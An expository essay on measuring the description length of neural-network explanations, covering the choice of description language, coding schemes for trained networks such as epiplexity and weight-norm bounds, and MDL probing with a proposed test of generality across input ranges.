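*Separating Circuits* (2021) presents Johan Håstad's theorem that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with d layers needs at least 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10) gates to compute the parity of n bits. Extra layers slow the growth, but for any fixed number of layers, the gate count eventually exceeds every power of n.

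### What this means for feedforward networks

A feedforward network sends its input through a fixed number of layers without looping back. Its neurons are more powerful than AND gates because they can add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. A fairly small network can therefore compute parity. Neuron k outputs 1 when at least k of the inputs are 1, and the next layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If three inputs are 1, neurons 1, 2 and 3 output 1, and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

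A list of these neurons needs ten entries for ten inputs and a thousand for a thousand, but the two sentences that define them cover any number of inputs. Those sentences stay short because "neuron k" works like a loop over the network's components. Translating the same network into an OR of ANDs would take 512 terms for ten inputs and would not show that the network works by counting.

The same problem could arise with a network that adds long numbers using a separate group of neurons for the carry in each column. A neuron-by-neuron explanation gets longer with every digit, even though the network follows the same general procedure in each column. An explanation that describes one column and includes the instruction "repeat for each column" hardly grows.

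The shorter version must state where these groups run out, since the network has only a limited number of them. This takes about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits for n columns. The groups must also work in the same way. If training produced a different arrangement for each column, the tester must describe each difference, and the description still grows with the number of columns. That growth would reflect how the network works rather than a weakness of the language.

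### Is any language privileged?

One reply is that these problems only arise in artificial cases. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls rigged machines a "philosophical nuisance". If someone hides a long string inside a new programming language, the string reappears in full when we translate the program into assembly language, the basic instructions of a computer. The *Treatise* suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. It also admits that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

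This reply deals well with Müller's million random bits, but it does not settle disagreements of a few hundred bits between two sensible languages. It also does not apply to lists of neurons or circuits without loops, which cannot run an interpreter.

A second reply is that the differences fade as data accumulate. Neth examines this reply for Solomonoff prediction, a method that gives higher probability to sequences with shorter programs. Versions based on different universal machines converge, but no computer can carry out the method exactly, and its computable approximations do not always converge. Explanations of networks face a similar problem, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Testers therefore have to compare the shortest explanations found so far. The lengths of these may differ because one person searched harder, and the invariance theorem puts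 no limit on that difference.

Müller tried to find a privileged machine mathematically, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to simulate. He considered universal computers simulating one another at random, hoping the process would settle into stable long-run probabilities that were highest for natural computers. He proved that no such probabilities exist for the set of all computers. They do exist for some smaller sets, but someone then has to choose the set.

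Müller concludes that every attempt of this kind must fail, because we can always rename the objects that the strings describe. An object that is simple under one encoding may be complicated under another, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either encoding. How much this matters depends on what we rename. Relabeling the 59 possible answers in modular addition adds at most about 266 bits to a description, a small amount next to the fair table's 10,400 bits. The effect of renaming entire tables has no such limit, since we could swap any table's name with that of a very simple one.

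A computer that is optimal by one criterion may still be a poor choice for measuring simplicity. *Algorithmic information and simplicity in statistical physics* constructs a universal computer that makes the constant in one physical theory as small as possible, and finds that it does not classify intrinsically simple states as simple. The paper's remedy is to modify an ordinary universal computer so that whatever was simple for it stays simple, but someone still has to choose the original computer. Delahaye and Zenil look for models of computation that produce similar outputs with similar frequencies, and treat that agreement as a sign that the models are natural. This could support a shared standard among those models, but it does not explain why other models should be excluded.

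## Ways to fix the description language before measuring

Nobody has found a description language that everyone has to accept, but a tester can limit how much the choice of language matters by following a few rules. Each rule removes one source of misleading lengths.

### One language, chosen first

The simplest rule is to choose the language before looking at the network. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use an example to show what can go wrong otherwise. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. We know only that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19 fit these values.

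In a language that covers all cubic polynomials modulo 19, specifying one takes four coefficients, or about 17 bits. Listing the three known values takes only 12.7 bits, so the cubic does not compress the data. But someone who has seen the values can choose a language in which every function begins with x³ − 4x² and only the last two coefficients vary. In that language, the same cubic takes 8.5 bits and seems to compress the data.

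Choosing the language first prevents this trick, but the tester still has to decide which language to use. The language of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, contains exactly as many functions as the tailored one, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the formal setup gives no reason to prefer it. A tester who knows the task can also bias the language toward one answer in advance, for example by including a word for modular addition.

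The tester should also write the explanation, the table and the weights in the same language. Our comparison of column addition with a table of sums broke this rule because it used 8 bits for every character of the procedure but a compact binary code for the table. If we write everything in characters, with commas between the sums, the table of one-digit sums takes 1,952 bits instead of 425. The full table then stays shorter than the procedure only until N reaches 15, instead of 23.

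An explanation in words is harder to compare with a list of weights, but a tester can first turn the explanation into weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) did this for parity in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They used a compiler, which translates a written procedure into the weights of a transformer, then measured the compiled transformer and one trained from random weights with the same code. The code relies on a prior, which gives each setting of the weights a probability P and so a length of −log₂ P bits. Weights take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values or need little precision.

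The compiled network took about 870 bits to describe and was right on every test sequence, including ones unlike those in training. The trained network took 2.8 million bits and fit its training data perfectly, but scored only 60.4% on the unfamiliar sequences. The hypothesis about description length predicts this result, although the trained network may have a much shorter description that the optimizer missed. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues found that training merged the prior's clusters into one, so the weights took more bits to encode than necessary.

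Shaw and colleagues also prove that some codes for transformers come within a constant of the best possible two-part code as the networks' resources grow. The constant does not depend on the data, but it can be large for a small network, and the tester still has to choose a prior.

### Charging for the library

A short explanation may depend on long definitions. Ebtekar and colleagues list several ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, and the words "Text of Hamlet", which are enough only for a reader who has memorized the play.

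A tester can correct for this by adding to the explanation's length the length of a definition for each primitive, meaning each operation that the explanation uses without defining. If several explanations share a library of definitions, the tester can count the library's length once and divide it among them.

Suppose an explanation of a network that adds modulo 59 takes 600 bits but uses a library of mathematical routines that takes 12,000 bits to define. Suppose also that a similar explanation, using the same library, works for a network that adds modulo 61.

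| What the tester counts | Explanation (bits) | Fair table (bits) | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 59, library free | 600 | 10,400 | Explanation |
| Modulo 59, library charged | 12,600 | 10,400 | Table |
| Modulo 59 and 61, library charged once | 13,200 | 21,600 | Explanation |

Counting the library's definitions toward the explanation's length makes the lookup table the shorter description, but adding a second task that uses the same library makes the explanation shorter again. A tester could therefore keep adding tasks until the explanation wins. To prevent this, the tester should list the tasks in advance and count only those for which an explanation using the library has passed its checks against the network. Some primitives will always go uncounted, because the definitions have to be written in terms of something. Counting the library leaves a smaller set of basic operations uncounted,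 so less of the explanation's length can be hidden in them.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose the opposite policy of taking all existing background information as given and counting only the bits needed for what is new. They want to predict as well as possible, so they see no reason to ignore useful knowledge. They prove that a rival predictor can save at most as many bits, up to a constant, as its own code contains about the data beyond what the background supplies. By the same reasoning, a new language that shortens an explanation by thousands of bits may well contain thousands of bits about the network, so testers can treat such a large saving as a warning sign.

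Leaving background knowledge out of the description length is reasonable when the question is how much a particular reader still has to learn. But the length then depends on the reader, and the background must exclude the network's weights and answers, or the explanation could just refer to them.

Even if the library's own length isn't counted, the explanation must specify which entries it uses. Picking one of 1,000 routines takes about 10 bits, so 20 calls take about 200. A library shortens explanations only by making some entries take fewer bits to specify than others. A library of every possible 1,000-bit explanation wouldn't shorten any of them, because it would have 2^1000 entries and specifying one would take 1,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book.

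### Comparing several ranges and several languages

If a language adds 1,000 bits to the addition procedure at every N, subtracting the procedure's length at one N from its length at another cancels those bits. Between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the procedure grows by about 7 bits and the table by about 1.4 billion bits, whether the procedure's library adds nothing to its length or adds 12,000 bits.

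Subtracting the description lengths at two ranges cancels the effect of the language exactly only when the language adds the same number of extra bits at both. If the constant in the invariance theorem is c bits, a description in one universal language could be c bits longer than in another at the first range and c bits shorter at the second, so the reported differences could disagree by up to 2c bits. For a language that cannot run a translator, such as an OR of ANDs, the growth in description length between the ranges may itself depend on the language, in which case subtracting doesn't help.

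The tester should report total lengths as well as differences in length, because the differences alone would make a list of the network's weights look like a perfect explanation.

Another precaution is to repeat the comparison in several languages and report whether the result changes. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to a theory based on Solomonoff prediction, where a claim counts as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. That standard is too strict for our test, because on a finite set of inputs someone can always design a language that reverses the result. Naming a few languages in advance is more practical.

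We already have four description languages for the table of sums. The table stops being the shorter description at N = 4 in the language with a single word for column addition, at N = 15 in characters, at N = 23 in the original mixture of English and binary, and at N = 115 in the language that needs 100,000 extra bits for the procedure. At N = 20, the procedure is shorter in the first two languages and the table is shorter in the other two. By N = 1,000, the procedure is shorter in all four, so a tester can report that result with much more confidence.

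A prior cannot replace this judgment. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no truly universal prior, using a generalization of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument. For any computable method of predicting bits, we can construct a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of the one the method considers more likely. A simple procedure generates this sequence, yet the method gets every bit wrong.

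### Compositional description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, separate the cost of describing a network's parts from the cost of relating them to human concepts. They draw the network as a diagram of boxes, which compute things, and wires, which carry information between them. The compositional description length of a model M with an interpretation I is

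L(M, I) = L(D) + Σ L(f) + L(I)

L(D) is the length of the diagram, and the sum is the total number of bits that specify what each box f computes. Together they make up the representation cost. L(I), the interpretation cost, is the length of the method that translates what the boxes compute into terms a person understands.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the shortest length of the explanation itself. The proof has two steps:

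1. Applying the interpretation to the function that the whole model computes produces the explanation. The explanation therefore needs no more bits than the function and the interpretation together.
2. The diagram and its boxes are enough to rebuild that function, so the function needs no more bits than they do.

Both steps leave out the few bits needed to specify how the pieces combine. The total is only an upper bound, so a large total does not show that the explanation has to be long.

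One worked example uses a classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colors. Each parameter takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16. In one version, a single box does everything. In another, a shared hidden layer feeds both the animal output and the color output. The last version removes the unnecessary link from that layer to the color output. The final column below shows the results at 100 bits per box or wire.

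| Version | Parameters | Boxes and wires | Bits at 16 each | Bits at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 256 | 3 | 2,096 | 2,348 |
| Shared hidden layer | 208 | 10 | 1,824 | 2,664 |
| Separate paths | 200 | 9 | 1,744 | 2,500 |

At 16 bits per box or wire, splitting the model into separate paths gives the shortest description. Above about 75 bits, the single box is shorter. Changing this one constant reverses the direction of the inequality, although Gauderis and colleagues consider the direction more important than the particular constants.

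A shorter representation may also use parts that are harder to understand. Their parsimony criterion covers this case. If M′ is a reorganized version of M with the same behavior, and L_rep and L_int are the representation and interpretation costs, then M′ gives a total at least as short exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

In the example, removing the link saves 80 bits, so it is worth doing unless it makes the parts more than 80 bits harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the animal and color paths does not make them harder to interpret.

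Researchers have no agreed general way to measure interpretation cost, so Gauderis and colleagues try to build it into the code. They set the representation cost to −log₂ P(M), where the coding distribution P gives more probability to models they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If P ranks models by how easy they are to interpret, any change that shortens the representation also leaves the parts at least as easy to interpret, and the parsimony criterion holds automatically.

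This guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about the ranking. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any probability distribution can count as a preference for simplicity, since we can always give more likely objects shorter codes. Choosing P is therefore another way of choosing the description language. For example, a distribution that favors sparse models would make a network look complicated if the network followed a general rule using many small contributions.

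To keep explanations faithful, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, whereas the two-part code adds the residual to the total. In the strictest version, the explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each box does to within that limit. This excludes an explanation that matches the outputs but misdescribes the parts. However, errors below the limit add nothing to the description length, so a tester has to add the bits needed to encode them before comparing the total with a table.

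### Lengths based on simple programs

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) define a small programming language with variables, addition, comparisons, simple conditions and loops. They show how to turn any program in it into a feedforward network that gives the same answers for inputs up to N.

One way to fix the description language is to write the network's weights using a set of ten symbols. Besides digits and punctuation, the set includes markers for weights and biases and a symbol that repeats a block a stated number of times. The description length is the number of symbols in the shortest string that produces exactly that network. Writing out a thousand 1s, with a comma after each, takes 2,000 symbols, but the repetition symbol reduces this to 15.

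The repetition symbol matters because a feedforward network can imitate a loop only with a separate copy of the same layers for each pass, and the number of copies grows with the largest value a variable can take. The code writes those layers once and states the number of copies, so the length grows only with the logarithm of that number. For a program with L statements and V variables, none of which exceeds B(N), Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the description length is at most

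c L³V² log₂ B(N)

where c is a constant that they do not calculate.

Chatterjee and Sudijono's main example is a program that checks whether a number is prime, with L = 11, V = 9 and B(N) = N². If c were 1, the bound at N = 1,000 would be about 2.1 million symbols, while a table with one bit per number takes 1,000 bits. With ten possible symbols, each takes about 3.3 bits, so the table would become longer than the bound only near N = 17 million. The bound grows logarithmically, as we expect for a general algorithm, but it is too loose for a comparison at moderate N. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect it can be tightened, because most of the weights in their networks are zero.

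Short descriptions are also linked to correct answers on new inputs. Suppose we train on n random numbers up to N and choose the shortest network that fits them all. The chance that it misjudges another number drawn in the same way is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. This holds because few networks have short descriptions, and a network that is often wrong is unlikely to fit every example by luck. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about 1/ln N of the time. The bound is therefore useful only when n is much larger than (ln N)².

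This guarantee does not extend to numbers above N. The construction builds a different network for each N, and Chatterjee and Sudijono state that their results do not cover generalization to longer inputs. A tester could apply their code to a trained network after rounding its weights to integers. But trained weights rarely repeat in neat blocks, so the result would probably be close to a plain list of the weights.

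### Weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity

The norm of a network's weights measures their overall size. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favors a small norm. If a small norm meant a short program, testers could estimate description length from the weights without choosing a language for explanations.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a relationship of this kind, although the title overstates it. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program for a function f. Let δ be the smallest step between allowed weight values, and let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Among all looped transformers that compute f, the smallest norm satisfies

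min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. If every nonzero weight is δ or −δ, the left side equals the number of nonzero weights.

The logarithm comes from the bits needed to locate the weights. Listing m nonzero weights takes about log₂ m bits for each position and a constant number of bits for each value, so a program of roughly m log₂ m bits can reproduce the network. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large matrix. For large enough K, a pattern with about K/log₂ K nonzero entries can hold K bits.

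For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. Musat's construction would need about 375,000 to store the program, because the ratio approaches 1 very slowly. The formula therefore gives a poor estimate for programs of the size a tester would usually consider.

The theorem also requires the network to apply the same layer repeatedly, have memory that grows as it runs, and keep its weights at a fixed precision, which excludes an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers. The result concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach. The parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues illustrates this risk, since training from random weights ended with a description thousands of times longer than the one they built by hand.

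For a trained looped network, Musat's argument still gives an upper bound on K(f) of about m log₂ m bits, where m is now ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ, but the bound also includes a term proportional to the norm, with an unknown constant. The theorem also doesn't suit the generality test, because it is about the limit of infinite complexity. Adding whole numbers of any size is a single function with a fixed, fairly small K(f), so the theorem gives no useful length for it.

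### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity allows a program to run for as long as it likes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to possible datasets X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

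where E is the average over the datasets. The length |P| of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator, for example, is nearly all entropy. A short program produces it, but no observer with realistic computing time can predict it.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produced little epiplexity or entropy, Rule 30 produced a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, and Rule 54 produced substantial amounts of both. All three rules are equally short, so epiplexity does not measure the length of the rule that generated the data.

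Epiplexity can also fall when the observer has more time. In another experiment with Rule 54, it rose with computing power and then dropped abruptly once a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice. Finzi and colleagues think this model learned the short exact rule, while weaker models had to learn many patterns that approximated its effects. A tester with a short time limit could therefore mistake a general algorithm for a bag of heuristics.

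One of two ways to estimate epiplexity from training runs is prequential coding, which encodes each piece of data just before the model learns from it. The model's loss at that point is the number of bits used. The estimate is the sum of these losses minus the sum of the final model's losses on the same data. If four items take 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits during training, and the final model needs 3 bits for each, the estimate is 4 bits. This is easy to calculate from an existing training run but does not strictly bound the length of the model.

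The other method, requential coding, trains a student model on data generated by a teacher model and counts the bits needed to specify that data to someone who already has the student. This gives an explicit code for the student. Requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as prequential coding, but the prequential estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one.

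To use epiplexity in the generality test, a tester would train a new model to predict the original network's outputs from its inputs. The epiplexity would describe the new model, which might use a different mechanism, so the tester would still have to check faithfulness. If the original network had stored answers with no pattern, and each appeared only once in the data, nearly all the bits would be entropy and the epiplexity would be close to zero. The tester therefore has to add the entropy and epiplexity before comparing the total with the table.

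### Which proposals give a usable number

| Proposal | Number for a real network | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | Yes, as an upper limit: 2.8 million bits for a trained parity network | Prior over the weights |
| Gauderis and colleagues | For the representation cost, but not yet for the interpretation cost | Coding distribution, cost of wiring, allowed error |
| Chatterjee and Sudijono | Possible after rounding the weights; the general bound has an unknown constant | Programming language, symbols, rounding |
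| Musat | An upper bound with an unknown term, for looped networks only | Reference machine, architecture, precision |
| Finzi and colleagues | An estimate for the outputs, not the mechanism | Time limit, model family, coding method |

The code used by Shaw and colleagues is the most useful starting point because it has already been used to measure a trained network and a general algorithm for the same task. The two lengths differ by about 2.8 million bits, so adding 100,000 bits for the compiler's library would not change which is shorter. To apply the code to an explanation of another network, a tester would have to compile the explanation into weights and confirm that the compiled version follows the same steps as the original.

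## Measuring code length with probes

Shaw and colleagues could encode their entire parity networks because the networks were small. For a large network, a tester can instead choose one intermediate quantity, such as the carry in an addition, and count the bits needed to read it from the network's activations.

### Why probe accuracy misleads

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To look for carries, a tester runs the network on many sums, saves the activations at one layer, labels each sum by whether its units column produces a carry, and trains the probe on the activations and labels. The network's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the carry on sums it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in a form this kind of probe can extract.

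However, high accuracy may be due to the power of the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A probe with enough neurons could compute the carry itself from activations that represent only the digits.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this effect. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The language model was not trained on these labels, so only the probe can learn them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

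A control task of this kind is a lookup table with one random entry per word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is too unlike language, because the best model for it only memorizes, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The objection is fair for linguistics, but the task's reliance on memorization is an advantage in a test of generality, where we want to compare the real quantity with a memorized table.

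### The sender, the receiver and two codes

Voita and Titov (2020) evaluate probes by code length instead of accuracy in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice has n examples, each with activations xᵢ and a label yᵢ from K possible labels. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

Without a probe, Alice needs n log₂ K bits to send Bob the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), sending that label takes −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits, so confident predictions take few bits when they are correct and many when they are wrong. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the code length must also account for the probe. This is the two-part code again, with the probe as the hypothesis and the labels as the data. Voita and Titov give two ways to include the probe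 in the code length.

The variational code includes it directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a probability distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution Alice learns in training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α and gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels, averaged over weights θ sampled from β. If a weight can vary widely without harming the predictions, β stays spread out and the weight takes few bits to send. Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, and Voita and Titov's version also removes neurons the probe doesn't need.

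The online code is the prequential coding that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity, and it never sends the weights. It has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
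4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain.

Bob can repeat every training step himself, so he ends up with Alice's probe without receiving it. With S blocks, the length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), for i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the number of labels sent, so the eleventh reaches 100%. Each probe therefore encodes about as many new labels as it has already learned from. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for longer, and the code gets longer too.

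### A short online code by hand

This example uses 16 sums, each labeled "carry" or "no carry", so K = 2 and encoding the labels without a probe takes 16 bits. The blocks end at 2, 4, 8 and 16 labels. The table uses made-up probabilities to compare the real carry labels with random ones.

| Labels sent | Labels already learned | Probability of the real carry | Bits | Probability of the random label | Bits |
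|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Total | | | 5.35 | | 16 |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, the probe gives each a probability of 0.98 in both tasks. Its accuracy on these examples is 100% in both, but the real carries took 5.35 bits to send and the random labels took 16 bits.

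As in the epiplexity estimate, Voita and Titov calculate the model's description length by subtracting the final probe's loss on the same labels from the total code length. If the final probe assigns probability 0.98 to each correct label, its loss on 16 labels is 0.47 bits. This leaves about 4.9 bits for the model of the carries and 15.5 for the model of the random labels, because the probe had to store the random labels one by one.

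### Parts of speech and random tags

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A word has the same layer 0 activations wherever it appears, while its activations in layers 1 and 2 also depend on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. In the control task, every word had a random tag, drawn according to how common each tag was. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The training text had 950,028 words, so encoding their tags without a probe takes about 5.2 million bits.

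| Layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies, whereas the real tag of "love" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 does not represent. But the random tags needed a much longer code. At layer 1, the code for the real tags was about half as long as at layer 0, and the code for the random tags was more than five times as long as that for the real tags.

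Most of this difference came from describing the probe itself, which took several times as many bits for the control task in both codes. With activations from ELMo's layer 1, the trained variational probe kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. A small rule was enough to map ELMo's activations to parts of speech, but the probe needed something closer to a stored list for the random tags.

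A short model code is not a good sign by itself. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) found that the model code was generally shortest for networks with random weights, because the probe could extract almost nothing from them and so had almost nothing to encode. The code for the labels was long instead. A tester therefore has to report both code lengths and their total.

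Voita and Titov also repeated the experiment with ten probe designs. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the designs, but the code was longer for the random tags in all ten. They describe code lengths as stable across designs. This is true of the real tags, whose online code at layer 2 stayed between 107 and 116 kilobits, but the code for the random tags ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits. The finding that random tags need a longer code is therefore more dependable than the exact length of the random tags' code.

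### Excess description length

The total length of an online code is hard to compare across datasets of different sizes. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that if the activations leave any uncertainty about the labels, every new label adds some bits, so the total grows without limit. The paper proposes surplus description length, which subtracts the bits still needed to encode the labels with the best possible predictor, but that predictor is usually unknown.

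Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract something that a tester can measure, namely the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source:

EDL = L_online − n × L_test

In the example with 16 sums, suppose the final probe gives probability 0.95 to the right answer on new sums. Sixteen new labels would then take 1.2 bits, so the excess description length of the carries is about 4.2 bits. With random labels, the probe can only guess, so 16 new labels take 16 bits and the excess is zero. The model part of the code for the random labels still takes 15.5 bits, but nothing the probe stored helps it predict new labels.

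Donoway and colleagues prove that excess description length is zero on average for random labels, and that it is never negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data. Training far past the point where the model starts to overfit can break this condition, and a negative value then means that training has damaged generalization. If the model approaches the best possible loss as the number of examples grows, the per-example difference between excess and surplus description length goes to zero.

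Excess description length is meant for fine-tuning, where it should help to distinguish training that brings out an ability a model already had from training that teaches a new one. The definition applies to any model that learns from examples, including probes. The value depends on the training procedure, so two probes with the same design but different learning rates can give different values for the same activations.

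### Prequential regret

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, apply the online code to whole networks. They subtract the final network's loss on its training labels from the online code length and call the result the prequential regret. Voita and Titov calculate the model's share of a probe's code length in the same way. In our example, the regret is 4.9 bits for the carries and 15.5 bits for the random labels. Unlike excess description length, which counts only what helps on new examples, regret counts everything the model stored.

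The online code never encodes the weights, but Yang and colleagues prove that its regret can still bound their length. If training involves no randomness, the average regret is at least the average number of bits needed to specify the trained weights, using a code that gives shorter strings to weights that the training procedure produces more often from the same inputs.

The guarantee requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as much probability as would someone who knew only the inputs, the final weights and how training turns labels into weights. This condition can fail when the network fits its data badly, or when it memorizes so strongly that the weights nearly determine the labels. The second case is a problem for a test of generality, because the guarantee may not cover a network that has stored a lookup table. Yang and colleagues have no way to check the condition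 directly for a real network.

They also derive a limit on the number of test errors from the regret, assuming the training and test sets are a random split of the same pool. The limit therefore does not apply to inputs outside the training distribution, such as longer numbers.

They compared the regret with the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.92 for both the gap in loss and the gap in errors. The only other measure in the comparison based purely on the complexity of the weights had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation was above 0.9 across 99 networks. Three of those had negative regret, which cannot be a limit on any length, and all three fit their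 training data very poorly. These correlations are strong, but they come from one family of image networks with varied depth and training settings, and they do not show that a network with low regret follows a rule.

### A design for nested input ranges

One could test generality by measuring the code length for an intermediate quantity on one range of inputs, and then how many bits each wider range adds. No published study appears to have done this, so the design below is a proposal.

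Take a network that adds two numbers, and probe for the carry from the units column. The definition of this carry does not change with N, so any extra bits have to come from the activations or the probe. The first region contains pairs of numbers below 100, and the second contains pairs below 1,000 with at least one number of 100 or more. The test would go as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 sums from each region and confirm that the network answers them correctly.
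2. Run the online code on the first region.
3. Continue into the second region with the trained probe, keeping the old sums in its training set, and count only the bits for the new labels.
4. Run a new probe on the second region alone.
5. From the result of each run, subtract the loss of its final probe on further sums from the same region, which gives an excess description length.

Suppose the new probe has an excess of 300 bits in the second region. If the continued probe has an excess of only 10, the rule it learned on small numbers also works on larger ones, and the network represents the carry in much the same way in both regions. If its excess is also about 300, the probe has to learn the second region from scratch, as we would expect if the network had separate mechanisms for each range. Its excess could also be more than 300, because each confident mistake on the new sums adds many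 bits. Repeating this at N = 10,000 and beyond would give a growth curve for this one quantity.

Measuring each region separately matters because only 1% of pairs of numbers below 1,000 have both numbers below 100. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves 1 bit per example on 1% of the data saves only about 0.01 bits per example on average across all the data. If the tester sampled evenly from the full range, a change in how the network represented small numbers would hardly affect the result.

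The probe itself might also produce a flat curve. Whether the units column carries depends only on the two units digits, which have 100 combinations at every N. A probe with hidden neurons could learn a table of those combinations from activations that represent only the digits, and the same table would work in every region. The tester should therefore repeat the whole procedure on the network's embeddings and on a copy of the network with random weights, and count only the reduction in code length relative to these baselines. A linear probe would also help, since Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective at similar accuracy when predicting parts of speech.

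The sample must also be large enough to include every combination of units digits, which takes about 520 random sums on average. If a region had only 200 sums, the code would still use extra bits to encode combinations that the probe had not been trained on.

Another risk is that the probe detects which region a sum comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar risk, that a probe might only detect how far along a chain of reasoning a state comes from. One of its control tasks shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position alone cannot explain any advantage the real probe has over the control. Shuffling the carries within each region would control for region in the same way.

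### Studies that come close

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to detect errors on bare arithmetic questions. Without further training, the probes were still about 85% accurate on arithmetic inside written-out reasoning. This shows that a probe can carry over to a new format, but the paper does not test larger numbers or measure code length.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probed for carries in the open language model Olmo-3-7B on sums of two, four and six digits. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71–74% of the time, compared with 55–57% for always guessing the more common answer. Dalton trained the probes on all three lengths together and reports accuracy, so we cannot tell from these results whether the longer sums would have needed extra bits.

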